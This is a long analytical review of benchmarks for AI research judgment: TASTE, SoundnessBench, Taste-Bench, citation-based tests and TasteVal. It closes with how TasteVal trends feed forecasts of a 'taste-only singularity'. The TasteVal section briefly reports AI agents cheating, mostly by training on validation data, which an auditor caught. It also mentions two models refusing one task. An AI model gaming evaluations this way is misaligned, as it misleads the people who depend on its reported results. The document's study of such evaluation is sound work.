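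The order of the two proposals also matters. Swapping them changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated probabilities by 24 percentage points on average. Most of that is inconsistency, because repeating the question in the same order changed them by 19 points. For Fable 5, both figures were about 4 points. The benchmark averages over the two orders, which cancels a consistent preference for the first position but can't produce a preference between the proposals if the model has none. Across the 19 models, those more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.46).

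Newer models haven't obviously improved. Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November 2026 and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two other recent models scored near chance. A below-chance score can arise in several ways, so it doesn't necessarily mean that a model's judgment is worse than random guessing.

One is bad luck, which the overlap between pairs makes more likely. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, so a model that misjudges one of them can lose ten points out of 92 through a single mistake. In the worst case, a guesser's opinion of each of those four proposals settles all ten of its pairs, while the other 52 pairs are independent. The standard deviation of the guesser's score is then

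$$\frac{\sqrt{4 \times 25 + 52 \times 0.25}}{92} \approx 11.6\%$$

compared with 5.2% if all 92 pairs were independent. A model with no judgment whatever could then easily score anywhere from 27% to 73%. The truth is probably somewhere between these two cases.

A model can also score below chance because it has a consistent taste that the raters don't share. A model that reliably got 41% could get 59%, about the same as Kimi K3, by reversing every answer. The fourth column of the table suggests that this happens. On the 52 pairs without the most repeated proposals, Gemini 3.1 Pro gets 27% and Opus 4.6 gets 29%, about three standard errors below 50% if those pairs are independent (some still share proposals). Opus 4.6 is a special case because it wrote the proposals and graded them in several of the selection rounds. It had mostly removed the differences in quality it could see before any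 human read the proposals, so the differences that remained were the ones it was bad at judging. A benchmark built from another model's proposals might therefore rank the models differently.

### Ten minutes per proposal

Readers of the paper objected that neither the human raters nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The raters had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals alone and another 60 minutes to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. The models wrote fairly short answers and didn't search the literature. Other readers pointed out that only the raters could revise their views after talking to a colleague, and that human agreement rose above chance only among confident judgments made after these discussions.

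The benchmark's developers accepted the facts behind the second complaint. They replied that a capable reasoning model should benefit more from extra thinking time than from a scripted debate with a copy of itself. Fable 5 does improve when it reasons for longer. But they granted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. That is narrower than the claim people are likely to remember, that AI models have worse taste than human experts.

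The complaint about time seems strongest for the labels. Misreadings and gaps in knowledge of earlier work caused 26% of the recorded disagreements, and both should become rarer if raters have an hour per proposal instead of ten minutes. More time would do less to reduce disagreements caused by different priorities. A rerun with fewer proposals and longer reading would show how much of the disagreement came from haste, and might also recover some of the closer cases that the current filters discard.

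### Labels from conference reviewers

Conferences already collect more expert ratings than any benchmark team could afford. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started from 35,209 papers submitted between 2022 and 2026 to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. ICLR reviewers score soundness separately, so the benchmark could focus on whether the proposed experiments can test the hypothesis, setting aside novelty and importance. Ho and colleagues kept papers whose reviewers were reasonably confident and close to unanimous, and dropped those with middling scores. A language model then extracted the hypothesis and experimental plan from each paper, leaving out the results. The benchmark has 1,099 proposals, 641 with high soundness scores and 458 with low ones.

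The narrower question removes much of the dispute about priorities that affects TASTE, but outcome bias may have affected the labels, because ICLR's reviewers had read the whole paper, including the results. A reviewer might call a design unsound because its results were unconvincing. To check this, Ho and colleagues recruited 12 machine-learning researchers, who judged 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. Each proposal had only one judge, so these judgments don't measure how often the researchers would have agreed with each other.

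The models approved most proposals, whether sound or unsound. With an ordinary prompt, 12 models accepted an average of 91.8% of the sound proposals and 74.0% of the unsound ones. They also accepted 64.8% of the proposals that the 12 researchers judged unsound, so the reviewers' knowledge of the results can't fully explain the high acceptance rate. Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong. Acceptance of unsound proposals fell to 19.9%, but the models accepted only 36.2% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4, which had performed best with the ordinary prompt, rejected every proposal.

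Averaging a model's accuracy on sound proposals with its accuracy on unsound ones measures how well it tells them apart, separately from how readily it approves. Guessing gives 50%, and the models averaged 58.9% with the ordinary prompt and 58.2% with the strict one. The strict prompt changed how readily they approved proposals but barely changed their average ability to discriminate, although some models improved and others got worse. TASTE can't detect leniency because one of the two proposals always has to win. A model that judges every proposal sound could do well on TASTE and still be useless for deciding whether a project should start.

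Both benchmarks discard cases on which experts are unsure, and experiments at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, show that such cases are common. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2021 committees disagreed on 23% of the papers. About half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated the process, as in 2014.

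The committees thus agreed on 77% of papers, the same figure as for TASTE, but chance alone would produce more agreement between committees than between TASTE's raters. If two committees each accepted about a quarter of papers at random, they would agree 62.5% of the time, mostly on rejections. The committees covered about 39% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. TASTE's raters covered 54% on the filtered pairs, but only 6% in their first impressions of unfiltered ones. It isn't surprising that the committees did better than those first impressions, since each decision drew on several reviewers who had a finished paper to read. People choosing between research directions have only the plans, and the highest recorded agreement on plans comes from pairs that one confident rater had already scored far apart.

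## Choices scored by what happened later

Old agent runs and published papers record research choices and their outcomes, so they can supply many labels without expert raters. But an outcome depends on much more than the choice, and the records cover only directions that someone pursued.

### From old runs to 502 questions

Pan and colleagues built Taste-Bench from two collections of agent runs. For engineering, they ran GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 agents 2,677 times on 517 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a test of changes to real software. For research, they used 1,132 transcripts published by the evaluation organisation METR, in which older Claude and DeepSeek agents worked on 47 AI research tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, then searched the transcripts for decision forks.

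Some forks come from parallel attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol read one successful and one unsuccessful attempt at the same task, found where their approaches diverged, and described each approach as a neutral next step. The successful attempt's approach is the correct answer. A tested model sees the task, the successful attempt's transcript up to the fork, and the two options. The other option is therefore what a different agent did from a similar but not identical position.

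Other forks come from detours, where an agent commits to an approach, fails, switches to another and finishes the task. The tested model sees the transcript up to just before the mistake and chooses between the abandoned approach and its replacement. GPT-5.6 Sol had to quote the commitment, failure, recovery and success word for word, and a script checked the quotations. A detour question tests whether a model can spot a mistake earlier than the agent that made it. The comparison slightly favors the replacement, because the agent chose it knowing that the first approach had failed.

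This search produced 4,657 candidate forks, of which 1,809 met the rules in GPT-5.6 Sol's instructions. Four other language models then tried to answer each question from the two options alone, and Pan and colleagues discarded it as trivial if all four succeeded. One option in a discarded question was to hard-code the answers to three problems and return nothing for the rest. The filter was badly needed because, on the proposed engineering questions from parallel attempts, the four models picked the labelled option 76% to 86% of the time without seeing the task.

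That left 729 questions. The same four models read the full record of each, including the outcomes, and a question was kept only if all four agreed with its label. One rejected question concerned an attack on an image classifier. When the choice was made, the evidence favoured a method with an 80% success rate over one with 43%, but the weaker method was labelled the better choice because the stronger one later ran out of time. The filter therefore removes some questions whose labels penalise a good decision because it ended badly.

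Of the 502 remaining questions, 390 are about software engineering and 112 are about research. 48 of the research questions come from parallel attempts at just eight tasks. Pan and colleagues weight the two subjects equally in their headline average.

### The damaged language model

One research fork comes from a task in which an agent must repair a damaged language model. The damage affects only the token embeddings, the table that turns each word fragment into a list of numbers, and raised the model's loss (its prediction error) from about 2.55 to 10.5. The agent may train on supplied text and consult a smaller, undamaged model. Before the fork, it filled the table with random numbers, which made the loss worse, and its attempts at training timed out. It also noticed that the damaged embeddings were about half as long as the smaller model's and suspected that something had scaled them down.

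One option is to keep the damaged table and train it while freezing the rest of the model. The other is to try a finer range of multipliers for the whole table. The attempt that trained the table reached a loss of 7.38, while the best multiplier reached 10.15, so training the table is labeled the better choice.

Even without hindsight, a good researcher might have chosen training, because it can correct many kinds of damage, while a multiplier can only undo damage that scaled every entry equally. But the earlier timeouts were a reason to avoid training, and one run per option is too few to estimate how likely another timeout was. The label shows only that training beat the multiplier, not that it was a good plan, since neither attempt came close to repairing the model.

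### Reading, weighing and foresight

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average of the 14 models tested, 59.7%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 59.5%. Guessing would score 25%, because a model gets credit only if it answers correctly in both option orders. On the research questions alone, Claude Opus 5 led with 64.3%, two questions ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Pan and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 judge how far past the fork an observer would need to see before the labelled choice was clearly justified.

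| Where the deciding evidence lies | Questions | Mean of 14 models | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact in the transcript | 158 | 62.3% | 79.7% |
| Hints in the transcript that suffice together | 219 | 42.9% | 57.5% |
| The first observation after the fork | 56 | 31.5% | 44.6% |
| A completed check or further work | 69 | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The mix of question types explains little of this fall. If accuracy depended only on subject and on whether a fork came from parallel attempts or a detour, the mean would fall from about 48% in the top row to 44% in the bottom row.

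The questions in the top row seem to test reading more than judgment. An error message or stated constraint rules out one option, and the model has to find it in a transcript that typically runs to dozens of steps. Finding that line is part of research, but it is a different skill from choosing well under uncertainty. Pointing the model to the line and asking again would separate the two. If accuracy rose to nearly 100%, that would show the difficulty was in the reading.

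Weighing hints is closer to what most people mean by research judgment. In one published example, an agent searching for a formula has found that the target is $1/X_4$ plus an unexplained remainder. The remainder depends strongly on $X_3$ and ranges from 0.541 to 1.000. The agent can fit it with a straight line in $X_3$ or try functions such as cosine. Cosine is the correct choice, and someone who remembers that the cosine of 1 is about 0.540 and the cosine of 0 is 1 has a good reason to try it, so the question still tests mathematical knowledge as well as judgment.

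GPT-5.5 classified 377 of the 502 questions as needing no evidence from after the fork. The labels for the other 125 are the hardest to defend, though these questions might seem to be the real test of foresight. GPT-5.5 had the labelled answer when it assigned the levels. If the transcript favoured the option that later lost, it could hardly justify the winner, so GPT-5.5 would tend to place the question in one of the later levels. A careful judge of the visible evidence would also do badly on such questions, so part of the fall in accuracy may come from how the levels were defined.

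The scores in the bottom row support this interpretation. They are near the 25% expected from guessing separately in each order, but a model that always chose the same direction in both orders, without knowing which was better, would score 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the same direction in both orders on 448 of the 502 questions (89%), so without any knowledge it would score about 45%. If it was equally consistent on the 69 questions in the bottom row, its 21.7% means that it picked the losing direction about three times as often as the winning one.

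The way the questions were built probably contributes to this. Of those 69 questions, 45 are detours, in which a capable agent had already chosen the losing option. The trivial filter also removes questions whose winning option looks better on its face. Both steps favour forks where the obvious choice was wrong. This makes the test demanding, but the scores don't show how often a model would choose well at an ordinary fork.

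### What the human review validates

Two reviewers checked the labels after reading what happened on each branch. The 98.8% agreement shows that the process rarely mixed up the branches and that people found the link from decision to outcome believable, but it doesn't show that the winning direction had the better prospects at the fork or that anyone could have identified it there.

The figure also leaves out 28 of the 200 judgments, in which a reviewer thought that neither decision was better or that the choice didn't explain the difference in outcomes. The reviewers had chosen a direction before seeing the outcomes, as the models had to, but Pan and colleagues calculated agreement only from the later answers, so there is no human score to compare with the 59.7%. If experienced engineers also did badly on the questions in the bottom row, that would suggest nobody could have known the answers.

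### Labels from the scientific record

Researchers can use published papers to score choices whose value takes years to show. TastyBench ranks 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how fast they gained citations in their first 15 months. Models compare short descriptions of the papers' ideas in pairs, and their score is the correlation between the resulting ranking and the citation ranking. Tong and colleagues ask which of two papers from the same field and period has more citations.

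Two other benchmarks use broader signs of approval. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) has models score 300 papers from six disciplines and compares their scores with a seven-part index. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) turns published articles into short research pitches and has models identify which of four journal tiers each came from.

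The remaining two compare agents' answers or proposals with papers published after a cutoff date. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has agents write proposals using literature up to the end of 2025, then measures how much the proposals overlap with papers from 2026. *ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) sets 500 tasks about AI research, such as predicting which direction will gain momentum or judging which bottleneck matters most.

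| Benchmark | Label | Results for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| TastyBench | Citations per month | All models tested did about equally badly |
| Tong and colleagues | The more cited of two papers | 81.6% for GPT-5.4 (guessing gives 25%) |
| Gao and colleagues | Index of citations, journal, team and novelty | Correlations near zero on three novelty measures |
| Gong and colleagues | Journal tier | 31.1% on average in management (guessing gives 25%) |
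| Zhong and colleagues | Overlap with 2026 papers | About 18% of the human level on ideas |
| Tian and colleagues | Agreement with later literature | 0.59 to 0.66 out of 1 |

These results differ too much to support one conclusion about research judgment. For example, GPT-5.4 predicted citations well in one test, while previous-generation models did badly at TastyBench's citation ranking. Much of the difference probably comes from what the models were allowed to see and what else affects the labels.

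### Fame, venues and large teams

Gong and colleagues object to using citations as labels because well-known authors and prestigious journals attract citations for reasons that have little to do with the choice of project, and because citations build up long after anyone has to decide whether an idea is worth pursuing.

Tong and colleagues tested how much author reputation matters in their data. They made 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same faculty member and came from the same quarter and subfield, and another 245 pairs matched closely by topic. Two models they had trained to predict citations still beat their untrained versions by 8 to 12 percentage points on these pairs, so reputation can't explain everything the models learned. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that these controls don't remove every bias, and that some important papers gain few citations at first.

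SciTaste-Bench includes the confounders in the label itself. Citations make up 29.5% of the index, the journal's standing 15.3%, and the number of authors and countries 10.1%. The other 45.1% covers the breadth of the references, disruptiveness (how far a paper breaks with earlier work), and two kinds of novelty. In the benchmark's own example, a 1998 physics paper on cooling trapped atoms scores 46.4 out of 100, with a team score of 13.8. If the same paper had come from the largest and most international team, with a team score of 100, its total would have been

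$$46.4 + 0.101 \times (100 - 13.8) \approx 55.1$$

Gao and colleagues set the weights in their index by measuring how well each component predicted citations or journal standing in 998 quantum-physics papers. This makes the index partly circular, because a component gets more weight if it tracks conventional success. They list the use of the same weights in medicine and finance as a main limitation, and suggest adding expert judgments in future.

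Some of the benchmark's test conditions let models look up citation counts, authors and journals. This raised several models' accuracy scores from roughly 20–33 to 47–52 out of 100. Looking up a citation count isn't research judgment, and nobody can do it for a project that hasn't started.

### Results and execution

Abstracts usually include a paper's findings, so a model that compares two abstracts may be judging results, whereas research judgment means choosing before the results exist. This could explain much of the gap between Tong and colleagues' test and TastyBench, which removes results from its descriptions. When Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked TastyBench's papers using their full introductions and methods, which often discuss results, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the citation ranking.

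Tong and colleagues also use pairs of papers with a large gap in citations, while TastyBench ranks papers on one narrow topic that had all gained at least 20 citations. TastyBench has only 38 papers, so a correlation below about 0.3 is hard to distinguish from zero. TastyBench calls citation velocity a flawed measure and declines to conclude that the models have worse judgment than people.

Removing the results creates a different problem, because the results still affect the label. Gong and colleagues cut each article down to its research question and theoretical framing, but the journal accepted a finished article. An excellent question with weak data may have ended up in a lower tier, and a model that rated the question highly would lose credit. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) suggests that this matters in finance. A model's overall score for a paper predicted whether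 one of the top three finance journals would publish it, and the useful information came from the model's judgments of correctness and exposition, which are largely matters of execution and writing.

### Editors and journal tiers

Gong and colleagues' management test has the best human comparison of the six benchmarks. It uses 120 pitches from 19 journals, with 30 in each tier. Eleven leading models averaged 31.1%, while the majority vote of 48 journal editors and editorial board members was right on 41.6%. This somewhat overstates the editors' advantage, because it compares a vote with individual models and leaves out 31 pitches on which the vote was tied. Individually, editors averaged 36.2% and junior researchers averaged 31.7%, about the same as the models.

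Asking for a tier also hides some of the models' ability to judge pitches. Six of the 11 models never put a pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of pitches in a single tier. When Gong and colleagues showed models two pitches from different tiers and asked which came from the higher one, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 77.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 78.7%, where guessing gives 50%. The models could evidently rank pitches fairly well but were too generous when assigning tiers, so the 31.1% reflects leniency as much as judgment.

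Four models that Gong and colleagues trained on past publications reached 55% to 59% accuracy, well above the editors. The pitches therefore contain signs of where the articles appeared, but not necessarily of their quality. Each tier consists of particular journals that tend to publish certain subjects and theories, which a trained model could learn to recognise. On shorter pitches with less of the original wording, one trained model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, although a larger model's fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%. Gong and colleagues describe journal tier as a proxy for how a field evaluates work, and warn that it may be biased towards incremental research and dominant schools of thought.

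### Fashion and memory

A paper can also do well because its subject is fashionable. Tong and colleagues' larger model, trained only on citations, correctly picked the paper with more online attention in 86.3% of pairs and the paper with better conference reviews in 88.5%. This may be evidence of a transferable sense of scientific value, as they argue, but a good sense of what is popular would produce the same pattern, since popularity increases citations and online attention and might also help with reviewers.

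Fashion matters most over short periods. Tian and colleagues use windows of three or six months for most of their tasks, which is long enough to see where AI researchers are heading but usually too short to see whether the work was worthwhile. Standards also shift over longer periods. A model that Gong and colleagues trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on articles published after June 2025, while the same model trained on recent articles scored 58.3%.

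Memory is a simpler problem. A model's training data may include the papers in a benchmark, or later papers that praise them, so its answer could come from memory. Testing on papers published after training solves this, at least until newer models are trained on those papers. Tong and colleagues' larger model scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, almost the same as the 82.7% on its main test. Tian and colleagues chose models whose training data should end before their cutoff dates, then searched 5,000 answers from two of them for the names of later developments. They found 117 possible cases and judged that none was a leak. The answers could still draw on later developments without naming them, which this search can't rule out.

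Zhong and colleagues have direct evidence that memory doesn't explain their results. Four of their six models may have seen some of the 2026 papers in training, yet these reached about 14% of the human level on ideas, compared with 26% for the two older models, which couldn't have seen any of the papers.

### Whether agreeing with a field is good judgment

If a model's proposals look nothing like the work a field goes on to do, that is some reason to doubt them, because the field's thousands of researchers have probably noticed things the model missed. But researchers also choose work based on funding, available data and what their peers are doing. A proposal that duplicates a forthcoming paper would match perfectly in IdeaTaste, though it is of little use to the person who makes it.

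The benchmark divides each idea into contribution type, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A language model then checks which parts of each 2026 paper appear in the agents' proposals and gives more credit for rarer matches. The human level is the overlap among the 2026 papers themselves, which is low (13.6% in research on machine-learning systems). The comparison favours the papers, because an author writing in June 2026 could respond to work from January, while the agents had only the literature up to 2025.

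To check whether unmatched proposals might be overlooked opportunities, Zhong and colleagues asked 11 reviewers to assess 96 proposals and 96 papers without knowing which were which. Unmatched proposals averaged 46.6 out of 100 for expected success, compared with 54.2 for matched ones. They conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. The two groups' overall ratings were almost the same, 37.9 and 39.2, and each group had only 48 proposals. The reviewers also guessed that most of the proposals were AI-generated, which may have affected their scores.

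Comparing models gives even stronger evidence against using matching to measure quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the highest-rated model at 46.9, close to the papers' 49.5. On machine-learning systems, with the simplest setup, its proposals matched only 0.9% of the papers' content, compared with 4.3% for Llama 4 Scout. The exact ratings are uncertain because only 16 proposals per model were reviewed, but a measure of good judgment shouldn't rank the worst-rated model first. One possible explanation is that vague proposals are easier to match.

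*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) makes a more modest claim for a similar task, which it calls idea forecasting. A model reads the past papers on a topic and proposes five ideas, and each idea counts as realised if a matching paper appears in the next three months. The paper doesn't score models on how many of the later ideas they anticipate, because nobody can list every valid future idea. These forecasts could help a researcher find a promising subject or avoid a crowded one.

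ForeSci illustrates how a forecast can differ from advice. Tian and colleagues asked for a ranking of research options for a hypothetical team, and one model put the evaluation of embodied AI (systems that act in the physical world) last because the tools were immature. The model scored 0.89 out of 1 for supporting its answer with earlier papers, but only 0.20 for agreement with the later literature, where the same gap became the top priority. Tian and colleagues treat this as persuasive reasoning that leads to the wrong conclusion. But missing tools can be a good reason for a small team with a few months to choose something else, even if they may well be the most important thing for a field with many laboratories to work on.

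## Final results of complete research runs

A benchmark doesn't need expert labels or old records if agents carry out their own choices and the benchmark scores the results. But good code also improves the results, so TasteVal (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) splits the work between two AI models.

### One model decides and another writes the code

The tested model acts as the Researcher. It reads the task, studies the training and validation data, and describes an experiment in ordinary language. It can search the web but may not write or run experiment code. A second model, the Coder, implements and runs the experiment on one H100 (a graphics processor common in AI laboratories) and reports the results. The Researcher interprets them and decides what to try next. The Coder is Claude Opus 4.8 in every run, and it isn't told whether its instructions come from a person or a model.

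Several rules keep the Coder's own judgment out of the results. The Coder may not fill in important missing details, explain a result or suggest a next step. A monitoring model rejects any description that would leave research decisions to the Coder, and a second model rejects reports that contain advice. In the web-text example, a Researcher that wrote "remove the low-quality pages" would probably have to rewrite the description to specify which pages it meant.

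A run lasts until its experiments have used 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours have passed. The Researcher's reasoning uses no GPU time, so only the 120-hour limit applies to it. The Researcher sees each submission's score on the validation data but not on the test data. The result of the run is the test score of the submission the Researcher marks as official.

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks and keep them private so that solutions don't end up in training data. The tasks include choosing pre-training data, fine-tuning models, modelling human preferences and defending models against adversarial prompts. Twenty models each made six attempts at every task, except that Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one. The 24 experts worked with the same Coder and limits. TasteVal compares a model's average over its attempts with the best human attempt at each task.

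Cheating could also produce a good final score, so an AI auditor checked every submission. Jaffe and Sherburn discarded the submissions they confirmed as violations. The most common violation was training on the validation data. The auditor flagged no official submission from Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0 at its highest reasoning setting.

### One run scored twice

Suppose a model is scored on a scale where the weak submission is 0 and the best expert is 1. If the model reaches 1 after 20 GPU hours and finishes at 1.5, its performance multiplier is the final score, 1.5.

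The compute multiplier compares the computing each side needed to reach $s^*$, the final score of whichever run did worse:

$$M = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s^*)}{C_{\text{model}}(s^*)}$$

The expert did worse here, so $s^*$ is 1. We count the weaker run's whole budget of 40 hours, but only the hours the stronger run took to reach $s^*$. The model's compute multiplier is therefore 40/20 = 2.

The two scores can differ widely for a weaker model. If it finishes at 0.6, and the expert passed 0.6 after 4 hours, its performance multiplier is 0.6 but its compute multiplier is 4/40 = 0.1. Early progress is usually quick, so a run that gets more than halfway to the expert's result can look only a tenth as efficient.

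### Two trends from the same runs

The table gives both scores for some of the models, each at the highest reasoning setting tested in the standard setup.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

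Jaffe and Sherburn fitted trends by release date to the leading models' results on two measures of research judgment. The compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and has doubled every 3.0 months since (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0). The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (8.4 to 29.8), with no significant break in the trend.

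The conflict is smaller than it looks. In the table, the two scores roughly follow

$$P \approx 0.97 + 0.14 \log_2 M$$

so each doubling of the compute multiplier $M$ adds about 0.14 to the performance multiplier $P$. (This is only a rough fit to averages, and some models, such as o1, fall well below it.) If $M$ doubles every three months, $P$ rises by about the same amount every three months, which is a smaller and smaller percentage of its current value. A measure of compute can therefore double quickly while the final results improve by modest steps.

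Those steps have also come faster lately. The performance multiplier rose by 0.48 in the 30 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and by 0.44 in less than a year from GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5. This comparison uses only three models, but it suggests that the steady trend comes partly from counting in doublings. Doublings suit compute because zero hours means no computing, whereas zero on the performance scale is a weak submission that somebody wrote. If that submission had been bad enough to double its distance from the expert, GPT-4 would score 0.61 and Opus 5.5 would score 1.07, which is less than one doubling in over three years.

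The statistical test doesn't rule out a break in the performance trend either. The best candidate is the date of the break in the compute trend, with a p-value of 0.12.

The three-month figure is complicated to estimate because the simple ratio only works for models near the experts' level. A model's multiplier stops rising once the model passes the best human score, and models that finish below the expert's first submission all get the same multiplier on that task. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with whichever of three references (GPT-4, the experts and Opus 5.0) is closest to it in release date, then convert the result into expert units. The conversion ratios vary up to ninefold between tasks, but the median doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months when they compared every model directly with the experts or changed other parts of the method.

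### Large differences between tasks

Opus 5.5's compute multiplier of 2.30 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Opus 5.5 is the only model in the standard setup whose interval lies entirely above 1. It is fair to say that it did better than the experts, but much less certain that it did more than twice as well. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn report that a model's multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude from one task to another. The overall score is a geometric mean, so a model with multipliers of 50 and 0.1 on two tasks would average

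$$\sqrt{50 \times 0.1} \approx 2.2$$

and look much like a model that scored 2.2 on both. A laboratory would want to know which of the two it had.

Such differences could arise even if models don't have separate abilities for different tasks. The best expert on one task may have been stronger than the best expert on another. Also, if an expert's score barely changes over the last 30 hours, a model that finishes slightly ahead may have passed the expert's final score very early, so a small difference in score becomes a large multiplier.

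Both explanations would raise or lower every model's score on a task together, and there is some sign of this. The models' error bars are wide but highly correlated, so a selection of tasks that raises one model's score tends to raise the others' too. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore trust the trend more than any single score. If the models' ranking changed from task to task by more than variation between repeated runs of the same model could explain, that would be evidence for separate abilities. The published table averages over tasks, so it can't show whether this happens.

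### What a good result requires

The compute multiplier comes closer to measuring judgment than the performance multiplier does, since choosing experiments well should reduce the number needed. But knowing a good recipe at the start also reduces that number. A model that remembers the right method from a paper could get an excellent score with its first submission without ever having to interpret a surprising result.

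Jaffe and Sherburn have some evidence on how much the leading runs rely on published methods. They had another model, Fable 5.0, search the literature and classify 540 official submissions from 18 models. In runs with compute multipliers below 0.5, most submissions followed an existing recipe. Above that, most combined several published components. Some changed a component's structure, but none had a component new to the literature. About 1,600 other experiments from the best runs, including failed ones, had no new components either.

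The human experts didn't invent anything by this standard either. Of their official submissions, 20% followed a recipe, 72% combined published components and 8% modified one. The tasks evidently reward people and models for choosing the right components and combining them. This takes both judgment and knowledge, and the final score doesn't separate the two. One way to separate them would be to give every Researcher the same thorough review of the relevant methods before it started. If the differences between models then shrank a lot, much of the original gap probably came from differences in knowledge.

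The scores also don't fully measure how well a Researcher decides when to stop. It can cancel an experiment or drop an idea to free GPU time for other work, but the rules require it to use the whole budget, so it never has to decide whether the project is still worth pursuing. If it passes the expert's final score at hour 20 and wastes the next 20 hours, its compute multiplier in a direct comparison doesn't fall.

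Agreement between the two multipliers says little about validity, because both come from the same runs and share their luck.

### Letting the same model write the code

Splitting the work might make a model look worse than it is, because the Researcher can't inspect the code or notice something odd in the logs. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs on all eight tasks, with six runs per task. Its compute multiplier was 0.80 when it did both jobs and 0.84 when it directed a separate Coder. The ratio of the split-work figure to the combined one is 1.05, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.69 to 1.67.

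The split is unlikely to have been a large handicap, at least for this one model, though the interval runs from a 31% reduction in score to a 67% increase. The averages were similar even though Opus 4.8 worked rather differently when alone. It did about three times as many training runs, scored its work about half as often, and cost about half as much.

The comparison can't show that TasteVal separates judgment from coding, because Opus 4.8 wrote the code in both versions, so coding skill hardly changed apart from a difference in the reasoning setting. The argument for separation is based on the design. All Researchers use the same Coder, so differences in their own coding skill can't directly affect the quality of the code.

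Indirect effects are still possible. A Researcher that can program may better judge what the Coder can do, and models from the same developer as the Coder may write instructions that it follows more easily. A stronger test would run several Researchers with two different Coders. If the Researchers ranked in the same order with both, it would be hard to attribute their scores to a good match with one Coder. It would also help to have several models do both jobs. If weak coders fell behind when working alone but not under the split, that would be direct evidence that the split removes some of the effect of coding ability.

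### Hiding the scoring rule

In the standard setup, the Researcher always knows what counts as success and gets a reliable score within minutes of finishing an experiment, but researchers at the frontier often have to decide how to measure progress. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks that withhold the scoring rule, the validation data and the validation scores, and tested two models on them.

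| Model | Standard version | Scoring rule withheld | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 49% (95% CI 19 to 104%) |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 40% (95% CI 13 to 110%) |

The compute multiplier roughly halves, although neither fall is statistically significant with only four tasks. The experts could see the scoring rule and would presumably do worse without it too, so 0.54 doesn't mean that Opus 5.0 is half as good as an expert working without it.

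Both models responded by building their own tests, but Opus 5.0's were better. It often used public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly held out some of its own training data, and its scores on that data often predicted the real scores poorly. The standard version barely tests the ability to decide what to measure, which is part of research judgment.

The similar percentage drops are consistent with one ability underlying both versions, but also with the simpler explanation that any Researcher loses about half its efficiency without feedback. The intervals are also wide enough to hide a large difference between the two models. Jaffe and Sherburn conclude only that they have no evidence of a different doubling time when the rule is hidden. A convincing test would need more models, ideally including some that do well in the standard version but are bad at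 designing their own measures.

### From the trend to a date for superintelligence

Whether research judgment is one ability matters a good deal for forecasts of AI progress. The AI Futures Model, a simulation by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, treats it as a single quantity called research taste. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes this as skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Automating coding makes experiments faster to carry out, while better taste gets more progress out of each one. Once AI does all the coding, the supply of computing for experiments increasingly limits progress, so the growth of taste becomes very important. If taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find, each doubling of AI capability can take less time than the last, even without more computing. The forecasters call this a taste-only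 singularity.

The compute multiplier fits this simulation because a Researcher with a multiplier of 2 gets as much from one hour of experiments as the expert gets from two. Jaffe and Sherburn wanted a score that forecasters could use directly, and several people behind the AI Futures Model helped design TasteVal. Early results had affected the forecasts by August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Eli Lifland raised his estimate for the growth of research taste from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, while Daniel Kokotajlo kept his at 3.

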